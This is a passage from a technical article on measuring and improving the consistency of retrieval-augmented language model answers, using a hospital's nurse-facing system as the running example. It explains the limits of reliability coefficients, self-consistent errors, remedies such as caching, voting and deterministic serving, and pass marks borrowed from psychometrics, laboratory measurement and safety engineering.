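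Reducing the largest component first is not always best. Suppose the pilot gives the same components as the worked example, nurses type their own questions, and the hospital wants to know the average score for questions like the ones it tested. The wording component is only 0.002, but a poor wording lowers the scores of all questions at once, so adding questions does not average out this effect.

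| Design | Runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, all in one wording, one run each | 200 | 5.3 points |
| 200 questions, all in one wording, five runs each | 1,000 | 5.1 points |
| 200 questions, 40 in each of five wordings | 200 | 3.4 points |
| 200 questions, each in all five wordings | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 questions, 200 in each of five wordings | 1,000 | 2.4 points |

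Spreading the questions over five wordings requires no extra runs and lowers the test's standard error far more than running everything five times. The wording component is uncertain, because an estimate from six wordings has a standard error of about 63% of its value. But even if the true value were only 0.0007, using five wordings would lower the test's standard error from 3.9 to 3.0 points.

A hospital that wants to find which questions get unreliable answers needs a different design. It has to use the extra runs on the same questions, and new wordings of those questions are the best use of them, as in the comparison of five calls. Measuring rare failures takes many more runs, and Gupta and colleagues note that ten runs per question give little precision for them.

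## What a reliability coefficient leaves out

The generalizability or dependability coefficient that a hospital calculates from its variance components depends on the test questions as well as on its RAG system. A system that is nearly always right can get the lowest possible coefficient, so the coefficient alone is not enough to decide whether to approve it.

### Two systems with misleading scores

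System A answers every question correctly 99% of the time. System B always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong. Both receive each question in one fixed wording, so the two coefficients are equal.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between questions | 0, because all have the same success rate | (1 − 0.5)² = (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| Variance between runs | 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 | 0, because no verdict ever changes |
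| Coefficient | 0 ÷ (0 + 0.0099) = 0 | 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0) = 1 |

A user should prefer System A, which gives one wrong answer in 100 instead of one in two. System B could be useful to an operator who knows which half of the questions it gets wrong and sends those to a person. The operator would need a fixed list of questions with a checked answer for each, and System A would still cover twice as many questions.

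For scores of 0 and 1, the total variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), and the disagreement rate is twice the variance between runs. It follows that:

coefficient = 1 − disagreement rate ÷ [2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy)]

The expression in square brackets is the highest possible disagreement rate at that accuracy. System A's runs disagree on only 2% of verdicts, but that is the maximum for a system with 99% accuracy.

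This can reverse the interpretation of real results. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that require several steps and tools. Accuracy rose from 6.6% for GPT-4o to 44.2% for GPT-5, and the coefficient rose from 0.30 to 0.63, which they describe as an improvement in consistency. GPT-5 is clearly the better system, but by the formula above, two of its runs disagreed on about 18% of verdicts, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's verdicts rarely changed because it nearly always failed.

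Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low coefficient may mean only that the tasks differ too little in difficulty. They also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the coefficient rises too. A developer who followed that advice would reject a switch from System B to System A.

A tester can raise the coefficient by combining two sets of questions. Suppose a system answers each question about fasting correctly 95% of the time and each question about drug interactions 30% of the time. The coefficient is 0 within each topic but 0.45 in a test with equal numbers of questions from both, although the answers are just as unstable as before.

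### A user receives one answer

Averaging several runs of each question also raises the coefficient without changing the system. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter gives the classical rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula. If a single run has a coefficient of ρ, the average of K runs has:

coefficient of the average = Kρ ÷ [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate unpredictable behaviour with an agent that has 73% accuracy and a single-run coefficient of 0.30. Averaging 21 runs would raise the coefficient to 0.90, but if two users asked the agent the same question, one would still get a correct answer and the other an incorrect one 28% of the time.

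In the worked example for the hospital, averaging scores over five wordings raised the dependability from 0.625 to 0.893. The higher figure describes how well the test measures each question's success rate. A nurse who asks once, in one wording, still gets an answer with the full single-run error. The nurse could not reduce that error by asking again and averaging, because answers such as "six hours" and "from midnight" cannot be averaged.

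The exception is a product that itself combines several runs, for example by generating five answers and showing the most common one. For such a product, one run means the whole procedure, from the query to the answer on the screen. The tester should repeat that procedure and calculate the single-run error from the results. The Spearman–Brown formula cannot predict this error because it applies to averaged scores, not to a vote among answers.

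### High agreement with changing answers

In *ClinSeekAgent*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system in which a language model searches a patient's hospital records over several rounds before it answers. They compared this agent with "curated input", where the model receives evidence that someone has already selected. In each mode, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1,800 questions about text records and 989 from a second benchmark that adds chest X-rays, five times each. The answers were often lists, such as a patient's next diagnoses, and the researchers scored them with F1.

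| Benchmark and mode | Krippendorff's alpha | Same score in all five runs | Same answer set in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text records, agent | 0.865 | 80.9% | 70.8% |
| Text records, curated input | 0.890 | 84.5% | 74.9% |
| Records and X-rays, agent | 0.882 | 70.5% | 29.7% |
| Records and X-rays, curated input | 0.907 | 73.4% | 41.6% |

Alpha was highest (0.907) in a condition where well over half of the questions got different answer sets, and lowest (0.865) in one where 70.8% of the questions always got the same set.

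Both results can be true because Wu and colleagues calculated alpha from the scores. Two different wrong diagnoses both score 0, so switching between them does not lower alpha. On the text records, about 10% of the questions in each mode kept the same score in all five runs while the answer set changed.

The gap is much larger for the X-ray benchmark, partly because many of its answers are free text. Wu and colleagues note that the wording often varied even when the findings were the same, so the 29.7% figure makes the agent look less stable than it was. If the grading was consistent, answers with the same content got the same score, which means the agent gave the same content every time on between 29.7% and 70.5% of these questions.

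Alpha also compares changes within a question to the spread of all the scores:

alpha = 1 − (average squared difference between two runs of the same question) ÷ (average squared difference between any two scores)

Suppose half of all scores are 0 and half are 1. Two scores picked at random then have an average squared difference of 0.5, so an alpha of 0.88 means that two runs of the same question disagree 6% of the time. If a question is run five times and the scores split four to one, four of the ten pairs of runs disagree. An alpha of 0.88 is therefore compatible with the verdict changing at least once on 15% of the questions. Small changes in partial scores have little effect on alpha because the differences are squared, and a change from 0.6 to 0.7 adds only 0.01.

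Wu and colleagues repeated the runs to check that the agent's advantage over curated input was not noise. Their data support this well, since the agent scored 1.6 to 3.3 points higher in every run. But a doctor who relies on a single list of diagnoses needs the last column of the table and a count of how many changes affect the content.

### Dangerous questions in a good average

Suppose the hospital's menu has 200 questions. The system always answers 150 of them correctly and 46 incorrectly. The remaining four are all about blood thinners, and it answers them correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 76%, two runs disagree on 1% of verdicts, and the coefficient is 0.97. A developer then corrects the 46 constant errors. Accuracy rises to 99% and the disagreement rate stays at 1%, but the coefficient falls to 0.49. The four blood-thinner questions are as dangerous as before, and nobody could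 identify them from these three averages.

A count of questions by outcome is more informative. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports one for GPT-5.1 on 200 multiple-choice questions that require a scientific simulator. Over repeated runs, the model answered 42 questions correctly every time, 40 incorrectly every time and 118 correctly only some of the time. Results varied between runs for 77% of the questions whose correct option was B, compared with 48% for D. Questions whose correct option was C were the most likely to be answered incorrectly every time (29%).

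The documentation system that Gupta and colleagues tested did not retrieve the correct page in any of ten runs for 30.6% of the questions. Some of these answers may still have been right, because another page can contain the same information. But a question whose correct page is never retrieved counts as perfectly consistent, and such questions raise the coefficient by increasing the differences between questions.

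### Errors that repeat every time

Asking a question again cannot expose an error that the model makes every time. Ganesh and colleagues give an example in a question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama 3 8B changed its choice of drug, which would at least warn a user who asked twice. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues argue that changing answers erode trust, while constant errors spread misinformation. Constant errors also need a different remedy, such as checking the answers against an outside source.

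Larger models do not necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers for each question that a model got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. As the models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Semantic entropy could not detect the self-consistent errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its score for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.88 for varying errors but 0.46 for self-consistent ones.

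Those models are now old, but newer work suggests that reasoning makes the remaining errors more uniform. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, so the parameters stayed the same. In all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions that the models usually got wrong, meaning more than half the time, from an average of 37% to 14%. Users are better off overall, but a tester who looks for errors by rerunning the system will find a smaller share of those that remain.

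Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples, with 50 per question in each test. On a set of science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The questions are very hard and GPT-4.1 is an older model, so the error rate for everyday questions should be much lower. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which language models selected genes from statistical results. Their selections barely changed between runs, yet some shared no genes with the correct set.

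Asking a second model may expose some errors that the first repeats each time. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Ding, however, found that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict. Both findings can hold because models can share more errors than expected by chance and still differ in most cases.

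Asking a model to check itself is less promising. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models produce something, such as an example of a concept, and then judge whether their own output was valid. Models whose judgments agreed more often with their output also reproduced more clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This kind of consistency differs from agreement between runs, and a correlation across ten models does not show causation.

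Most of this evidence comes from models that answered without retrieval. In tests by Ganesh and colleagues, retrieval corrected many constant errors. But if the search always returns the same outdated guideline, a second model that reads the same passages would not help.

### Where the coefficient is useful

The coefficient is better suited to comparing systems than to certifying one. If two systems have the same accuracy on the same questions, the expression in square brackets in the formula above is the same for both, so the system with the higher coefficient also has the lower disagreement rate. Mustahsan and colleagues suggest using the coefficient as a tiebreaker in such cases, which is sound when answers are judged as right or wrong.

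A reliability coefficient is also the right measure when scores are used to tell systems apart. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested 432 configurations of an AI agent on each of four scientific tasks, five times each. For the three tasks in its main comparison, differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores among runs that made a genuine attempt. A single run therefore has a coefficient of 0.46, and the average of five runs has a coefficient of 0.81. The paper concludes that five runs are enough, on average, to compare configurations, although the interval for any one configuration's score remains wide. The coefficient's dependence on the spread of scores between configurations is an advantage here, because configurations that perform almost equally well are harder to rank.

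The coefficient is also useful for designing tests, as in the D-study for the hospital, and the tester can convert it into an error in score units, called the standard error of measurement:

standard error of measurement = standard deviation of the scores × √(1 − coefficient)

For single runs, this gives 0.0995 × √1 = 0.10 for System A and 0.5 × √0 = 0 for System B. System A's error is small even though its coefficient is 0, because the differences between questions cancel out of the calculation. For a system that nurses query in their own words, the tester should use the dependability coefficient, so that the error includes the effect of wording. But System B still has the smaller error, so the tester has to report the error alongside the accuracy.

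### What to report beside the coefficient

A report on ten runs per question could describe the two systems like this:

| Quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 50% |
| Disagreement between two single runs, by verdict | 2.0% | 0% |
| Standard error of measurement for a single run | 0.10 | 0 |
| Questions right in all ten runs | 90.4% | 50% |
| Questions with mixed results | 9.6% | 0% |
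| Questions wrong in all ten runs | 0% | 50% |
| Single-run coefficient | 0 | 1 |

The figures for System A are expected values. The report should also give the rate at which answers disagree in meaning. Every figure needs an interval, and the report has to state whether the wording and the retrieved passages changed between runs. If the report includes a coefficient for averaged runs, it should label the coefficient as such and give the number of runs.

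A question answered correctly in all ten runs may still fail occasionally, since one that fails 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing all ten. *Beyond Similarity Search* counts a question as solved only if all three attempts passed, which is stricter than an average but would miss more of these rare failures than ten runs would.

The report should list the questions with mixed results and those that failed every time, along with the harm a wrong answer to each could do. A pharmacist can then see that the four unstable questions concern blood thinners and run them more times. Someone also has to check the reference answers against the current guideline, because if they are based on the outdated one, the same wrong answer would count as correct in every run.

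## Ways to make answers more stable, and their side effects

Once a pilot has shown where most of the disagreement comes from, the operator can choose a remedy for that source, since other remedies will achieve little. For example, software that removes rounding differences does not help when two nurses get different answers because they phrased the question differently.

| Remedy | What it reduces | Main side effect |
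|---|---|---|
| Frozen, versioned index | Retrieval variation | New documents reach users late |
| Deterministic serving | Rounding differences in generation | Slower or more expensive answers |
| Lower temperature | Random choice of tokens | The favoured answer may be wrong |
| Consistency training | Variation from wording | Remaining errors are harder to notice |
| Caching | All variation for an identical query | The first answer becomes permanent |
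| Majority voting | Whatever differs between the votes | Likely errors become more likely |
| Abstention | Unstable answers that reach users | Staff have to answer more questions |

### Freezing the documents

An operator can publish the index in numbered versions and send every query to the same version until the next release. Copying one finished index to all servers also removes the differences that arise when each server builds its own. If the system saves the version number with each answer, a tester can later repeat the search used for that answer.

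Freezing the index does not stabilize retrieval if a language model rewrites the question into a different search query each time, so the operator also has to store the rewritten query or make the rewriting repeatable. In the worked example, perfectly stable retrieval would remove at most 39% of the disagreement between reruns.

Keeping the retrieved passages stable does not always make answers more accurate. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, the Con-RAG study, tested giving all paraphrases of a question the same passages. Disagreement fell on every question set, but exact-match accuracy on the paraphrases rose from 55.0% to 58.7% on TriviaQA and fell from 36.4% to 33.7% on HotpotQA.

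Freezing the index also delays corrections. If the hospital changes its fasting guideline on Monday and releases the next index on Friday, nurses who ask about fasting get the old rule for four days. The operator therefore needs a way to release urgent changes early.

### Deterministic serving and lower temperature

Batch-invariant software, which always adds numbers in the same order, makes answers at temperature zero repeatable, but reports of how much it slows generation vary widely. Thinking Machines Lab needed 26 seconds for 1,000 short requests with normal software, 55 seconds with its first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of 34% and recommends the mode mainly for debugging. In *CoRun*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that one generation step for 32 requests took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. *EigenAI* (2026) reports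 only about 1.8% more latency with its own deterministic software. The models, hardware and baselines differed, so operators have to measure the slowdown on their own systems.

Making answers repeatable can also slow the service for users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which required determinism. The whole batch had to use the slower software, and total output fell by 56%.

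Newer methods keep the fast software and control the shape of the batch instead. Zhao and colleagues processed each prompt alone and then padded the batch to a fixed size, which cut the generation step from 88.4 to 32.6 milliseconds. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) fixes the layout only for the requests that need protection. One version added 0.5 to 0.8% to the latency of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Neither method guarantees the same answer after the hardware or software changes, so an update by the provider can still alter it.

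Deterministic serving may have little benefit when the output is short. In one test that Qi and colleagues describe, changing the batch altered the model's choice of action on only two of 188 queries. Deterministic serving also needs a fixed random seed if the temperature is above zero.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to train a very small model to avoid near-ties between tokens. The share of answers that batching changed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The benefit did not carry over to programming problems.

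Lowering the temperature does not slow the model, but zero is not always the best setting. In the Con-RAG study, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model answered 38% of the open-ended ELI5 questions correctly at temperature zero and 52% at 0.5. Disagreement between answers to paraphrased questions was about the same (64.7% and 62.3%). The accuracy gain is uncertain because the set probably had only about 100 questions, but there is no sign that temperature zero made the model less sensitive to wording.

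### Training for consistency

Con-RAG trains the language model to give similar answers to different wordings of the same question. For each question, the model answers six paraphrases four times each. An answer earns a higher reward if it shares more words with answers to the other paraphrases. On the four question sets with short answers, it also earns a reward for matching the reference answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when each paraphrase retrieves its own passages.

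| Question set | Disagreement before | Disagreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 22.2% | 8.7% | 56% | 77% |
| HotpotQA | 37.5% | 26.4% | 37% | 45% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.5% | 22.2% | 28% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 51.8% | 27.7% | 8% | 23% |
| ELI5 | 37.2% | 27.3% | 74% | 78% |
| Natural Questions | 46.8% | 40.7% | 61% | 59% |

Accuracy means an exact match for the first four sets and a grading model's verdict for the last two. The table covers only paraphrases, so it gives little evidence about identical reruns.

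The reward for correct answers explains only part of the accuracy gain. In a separate test on TriviaQA with the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 42% to 51.5% with the consistency reward alone, 54% with the accuracy reward alone and 60% with both. The study suggests that correct answers recur across phrasings and passages more often than invented ones, so rewarding agreement favours them. Rewarding agreement would not help on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

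A model can also earn the consistency reward by giving the same vague answer every time, so the researchers added a small penalty for moving too far from the original model on the two datasets with long answers. Shared words are a poor sign of success. On Natural Questions, ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers raised the word-overlap score between answers from 14 to 37, but disagreement in content rose from 46.8% to 63.8% and accuracy fell from 61% to 22%.

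The study argues that consistently wrong answers are preferable to inconsistent wrong ones because they are more predictable, but also warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative. The warning seems more important in a hospital, because two nurses who get different answers have a reason to check the guideline.

### Making the first answer permanent

Suppose the system has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Without a cache, if the same question is run twice, one answer will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time. If the system caches its first answers, every user will get right answers to about 80 questions and the same wrong answers to the rest.

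Average accuracy is still 80%, but the disagreement rate is now zero and the reliability coefficient has risen from 0 to 1. The cache has turned all the variance between runs into variance between questions. A tester who reruns the finished product would find no instability, although chance alone determined which 20 questions are wrong. Fixing the random seed has the same effect for identical input. Setting the temperature to zero can also make the system repeat a wrong answer.

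Caching works much better if someone checks the answers. The hospital could generate ten answers to each common question, have a pharmacist choose or correct one, and store that. The system should delete the stored answer when a relevant document changes. A cache that recognizes only identical text can still return different answers when a question is reworded, since "nil by mouth rules" and "fasting before surgery" would have separate entries.

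### Majority voting

Instead of keeping the first answer, a system can generate several and return the most common one. With five independent runs and only two possible answers, the vote is right if at least three runs are right. If each run is right with probability p:

probability that the vote is right = p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that at least three of five answers are correct is 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 = 0.94 for p = 0.8, and 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 0.32 for p = 0.4. Voting therefore raises accuracy on questions the system usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. If the wrong answers differ from each other, a correct answer can win with only two votes, so accuracy at p = 0.4 can be higher than 0.32 for questions with many possible answers.

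Voting also makes the product's answers more stable. Two separate votes would disagree 11% of the time on the first question, compared with 32% for two single runs. On the second question, voting would reduce disagreement only from 48% to 43%.

Voting can raise average accuracy even when it makes a correct answer less likely on most questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) had two small models answer 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting over 64 answers raised both models' average accuracy because large gains on a few questions outweighed losses on many others. Qwen2.5 7B's average rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, but a correct answer became less likely on 56.6% of the questions. Llama 3 8B's average rose from 27.3% to 31.3%, but a correct answer became less likely on 65.7%.

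Voting can even lower average accuracy. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five answers lowered accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 70.0% to 56.7%, though this is a loss of only four problems out of 30. More capable models have less accuracy to lose from voting, but also less to gain. In Althoubi's tests on a set of mathematics problems, going from one answer to eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points for reasoning models and 3.5 points for other models. Each gain closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy.

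### Votes that share a search

The formula assumes independent runs, but five answers from one retrieval snapshot all depend on the same search. Suppose the hospital's search finds the current guideline 80% of the time and an outdated leaflet the other 20%. The model answers correctly 95% of the time from the guideline and 10% of the time from the leaflet.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 78% |
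| One search, vote over five answers | 80% |
| Five searches with one answer each, then a vote | 93% |

With a single search, even a thousand votes could not raise accuracy above 80%, because nearly all the votes are wrong when the search returns the leaflet. With five new searches, answers based on the guideline can outnumber those based on the leaflet. New searches would not help if the search always returned the leaflet. If the question's wording were the problem, the system would have to rephrase it between votes.

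### Handing disagreements to a person

A system can also run the question several times and pass it to a person if the answers disagree. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) tests a rule that gives an answer only if at least four of seven samples support it. If the samples contain only two different answers, such as "six hours" and "from midnight", one of them always gets at least four votes, so the system never abstains. Requiring all five runs to agree is stricter, but if the system answers a question correctly 80% of the time, this rule would pass 67% of the attempts at that question to a person.

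On the 200-question menu from the previous section, the strict rule would nearly always send the four unstable blood-thinner questions to a pharmacist, because five runs agree on an unstable question with two possible answers only 6% of the time. But it would not catch any of the 46 constant errors.

Tests on real models also show that agreement between samples helps predict failures but does not reliably indicate a correct answer. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) found that agreement predicted failures much better than the model's uncertainty in a single answer did (0.78 against 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect). In Ding's tests, the correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was only 0.20 to 0.59. On science questions, the correlation was weakest for GPT-4.1, the model whose samples agreed most.

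*Confidently Wrong* (2026) asked three models financial questions and repeated each question eight times. Qwen3 8B gave unanimous but wrong answers in 19% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 14% and Llama 3.1 8B in 5%. Accepting only unanimous answers would have let through more than half of Qwen's errors. It would have caught most of Llama's errors, but would have meant flagging 64% of all Llama's answers.

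When a model is most confident, disagreement between its repeated answers is almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that, among answers to which two models gave a probability of at least 95%, self-consistency separated right from wrong with AUROCs of only 0.535 and 0.516, where 0.5 is chance.

More samples of the same kind are unlikely to fix this, but varying more of the system can help. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) tests systems that search several times before answering. Its method reruns part of the process after rephrasing a search query, treating earlier passages as unhelpful or questioning the final answer. The confidence score is the share of these runs that reach the original answer. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.82, over 5% better than existing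 methods, and matched them with about three runs instead of ten.

Comparing answers from different models can also expose errors that one model repeats. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), 100 samples from Qwen2.5 7B predicted its errors with an AUROC of 0.653, while agreement with two large models from other families reached 0.788. A typical pair of other models did not do significantly better than the 100 samples, and the large pair brought no gain for one of the five models tested. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) also found that adding other models helped, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of ambiguous questions, for example, accuracy on the 80% that the system chose to answer rose from 59.5% to 60.2%.

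Conflicting documents need a separate check. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) found that in one biomedical RAG condition with contradictory evidence, the model's own confidence predicted errors no better than guessing (0.478). A score designed to detect the conflict reached 0.718.

### The argument for keeping variation

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that developers should not try to make language models deterministic. A model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and in their view, reducing these to one answer hides what the model knows and how it can fail. They give four reasons:

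1. A single run per prompt underestimates both what a model can do and how easily it fails when the prompt changes.
2. Some abilities that emerge as models grow are visible in repeated samples but disappear from the results when testers record only the most probable answer.
3. Voting and similar methods need different lines of reasoning to compare.
4. Rare dangerous answers may appear only after many attempts, and once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system, it works every time.

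This argument is mostly about what evaluators should observe, and it is convincing on that point. The cached system with 20 permanent errors shows how much a tester can miss by seeing only one answer to each question. But users don't have to see the variation. An evaluator can bypass the cache and sample a hundred answers to the fasting question, while every nurse receives the same checked answer. Voting also hides the variation from users, because the system generates varied drafts but shows only one answer.

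Random sampling can also be repeatable. The software that LMSYS describes accepts a seed for each request, so a tester can use a hundred seeds to see the range of answers and later reproduce any of them exactly. The point about attackers is true but gives little reason to keep answers random because, as the refusal tests showed, someone with a 10% chance of success per attempt will probably succeed within ten attempts.

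Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is valuable for debugging and some audits, although their subtitle says that deterministic inference "kills". One of their own goals is the kind of stability the nurse needs, "semantic stability", in which the substance of an answer stays the same while the words may change.

Training a system to repeat one answer can make it less useful when a question has several good answers. If patients ask for a low-salt dinner, for example, ten different suitable recipes do no harm. The Con-RAG study acknowledges that enforcing agreement may suppress valid alternative views. A stable answer to a close legal question should therefore include the fact that the case is close.

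Variation can be appropriate when it adapts an answer to the user. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, argue that explanations of company policy or warranty cover should not change with the phrasing, while tutoring and health coaching can reasonably depend on the person. For example, a tutor might choose an easier explanation for a beginner. Random changes between identical runs do not adapt the answer to the user in this way.

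Suppressing variation also means users can no longer detect an uncertain answer by asking twice. The system can instead show users when its internal runs disagreed. Outside testers lose the same evidence if they can reach only the cached product, so they need access to uncached runs.

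## What level of reliability to require

A hospital deciding whether to approve its RAG system needs a pass mark, and it could adapt one from any of three older fields. Psychologists set minimum reliability coefficients for test scores, laboratories limit how far two measurements of the same sample may differ, and safety engineers limit how often a device may fail dangerously. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

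### Coefficients for test scores

The minimum reliability coefficient researchers quote most often is 0.70, which they usually credit to a 1978 textbook by the psychologist Jum Nunnally. *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* (Lance, Butts and Michels, 2006) reports that Nunnally accepted 0.70 there only for the early stages of research, to save time and energy. The required level rises with the importance of the individual score.

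| Use of the scores | Nunnally's level |
|---|---|
| Early stages of research | 0.70 |
| Basic research, such as comparing groups | 0.80 |
| Important decisions about individual scores | 0.90 at least, preferably 0.95 |

For the last of these uses, Nunnally found it "frightening" that testers tolerate any measurement error at all. At a coefficient of 0.90, a score's standard error is still nearly a third of the standard deviation (√0.10 ≈ 0.32). Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in 11 journals that cited Nunnally's book for the 0.70 cutoff. Only four of them concerned early research or the development of a new scale.

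A nurse acting on one answer about one patient is closest to the case in the last row of the table. The single-run dependability in the worked example is 0.625, so the hospital's system would fall short of even the lowest level. Because the coefficient depends on accuracy, a pass mark of 0.90 would be stricter for more accurate systems. It would allow two runs to disagree on 3.2% of verdicts at 80% accuracy and 0.2% at 99%.

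Whoever sets the pass mark also has to state which conditions the tester varies, because those are the conditions that count as sources of error, as the handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) explains.

### Limits on repeated measurements

In laboratory measurement, repeatability is agreement between results from the same method, equipment and operator within a short time, and reproducibility is agreement between results from different laboratories. The international standard ISO 5725 expresses both as limits in the units of the measurement. Two results should differ by more than the limit only 5% of the time, so for normally distributed errors the limit is about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 × √2). If a blood glucose test has a repeatability standard deviation of 0.1 mmol/L, two tests of one sample should rarely differ by more than 0.28 mmol/L. The people using the test have to judge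 whether that is close enough.

For a RAG system, the repeatability condition would be an identical query, sent twice within minutes to the same index and model. The reproducibility condition would use another wording, server or day. The tester could set a limit in milligrams on the difference between two doses, but most answers have no unit, so the limit has to be on the disagreement rate. If the hospital used the 5% convention, the system in the worked example would fail under both conditions, with 9.2% disagreement for identical queries and 12.0% for different wordings. A system that always quoted the outdated guideline would pass, because the disagreement rate doesn't measure whether answers are correct.

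### Limits on dangerous failures

IEC 61508 is a general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the emergency shutdown system of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range for the rate of dangerous failure.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure each time the system has to act | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
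| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The middle column is for systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the right-hand column is for those that act more often or continuously. (Rabanser and colleagues give 10⁻⁵ as the limit for SIL 4, but that is the lower edge of the band.)

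A hospital's RAG system answers far more than one query a year, so the right-hand column of the table applies, not the middle one. That column allows a SIL 1 system at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. At 100 queries a day, that is one dangerous answer in about 420,000 queries. A developer who used the middle column by mistake could easily conclude that a system giving dangerous answers to 5% of queries meets SIL 1. Testing alone also can't show that a system meets SIL 1, because the standard sets requirements for how engineers develop it.

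The statistics text *Reliability and Item Analysis* calls the reliability of test scores and the reliability of products "very different" concepts. A reliability coefficient of 0.99 is a ratio of two variances, 99% agreement is the share of answer pairs that match, and a 1% failure rate is how often one specified kind of error occurs. No general formula converts one into another.

If a share d of all answers is dangerous, two runs of the same question can differ in whether their answers are dangerous at most 2d of the time. Limiting dangerous answers to 0.1% therefore limits this kind of disagreement to 0.2%. But limiting disagreement does not keep dangerous answers rare, because the system may give the same dangerous answer every time.

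### The Princeton study of AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, took safety engineering as their model for testing AI agents. They grouped twelve measures into four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar steps and use similar amounts of computing |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rephrases the task |
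| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the consequences are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. For example, an agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of its tasks has a safety score of 0.99, which is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity. If safety counted as a quarter of the overall score, this harm would lower the agent's overall score by only 0.0025.

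Reporting safety separately only partly solves the problem, because an agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits more severe violations less often. A hospital would therefore need to count severe errors directly.

Agents are far from the reliability levels that safety engineers expect. In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. With five runs per task, these scores mean that two runs of the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. The least accurate agent succeeded on only 16.7% of tasks but still scored 0.80 because it failed so consistently.

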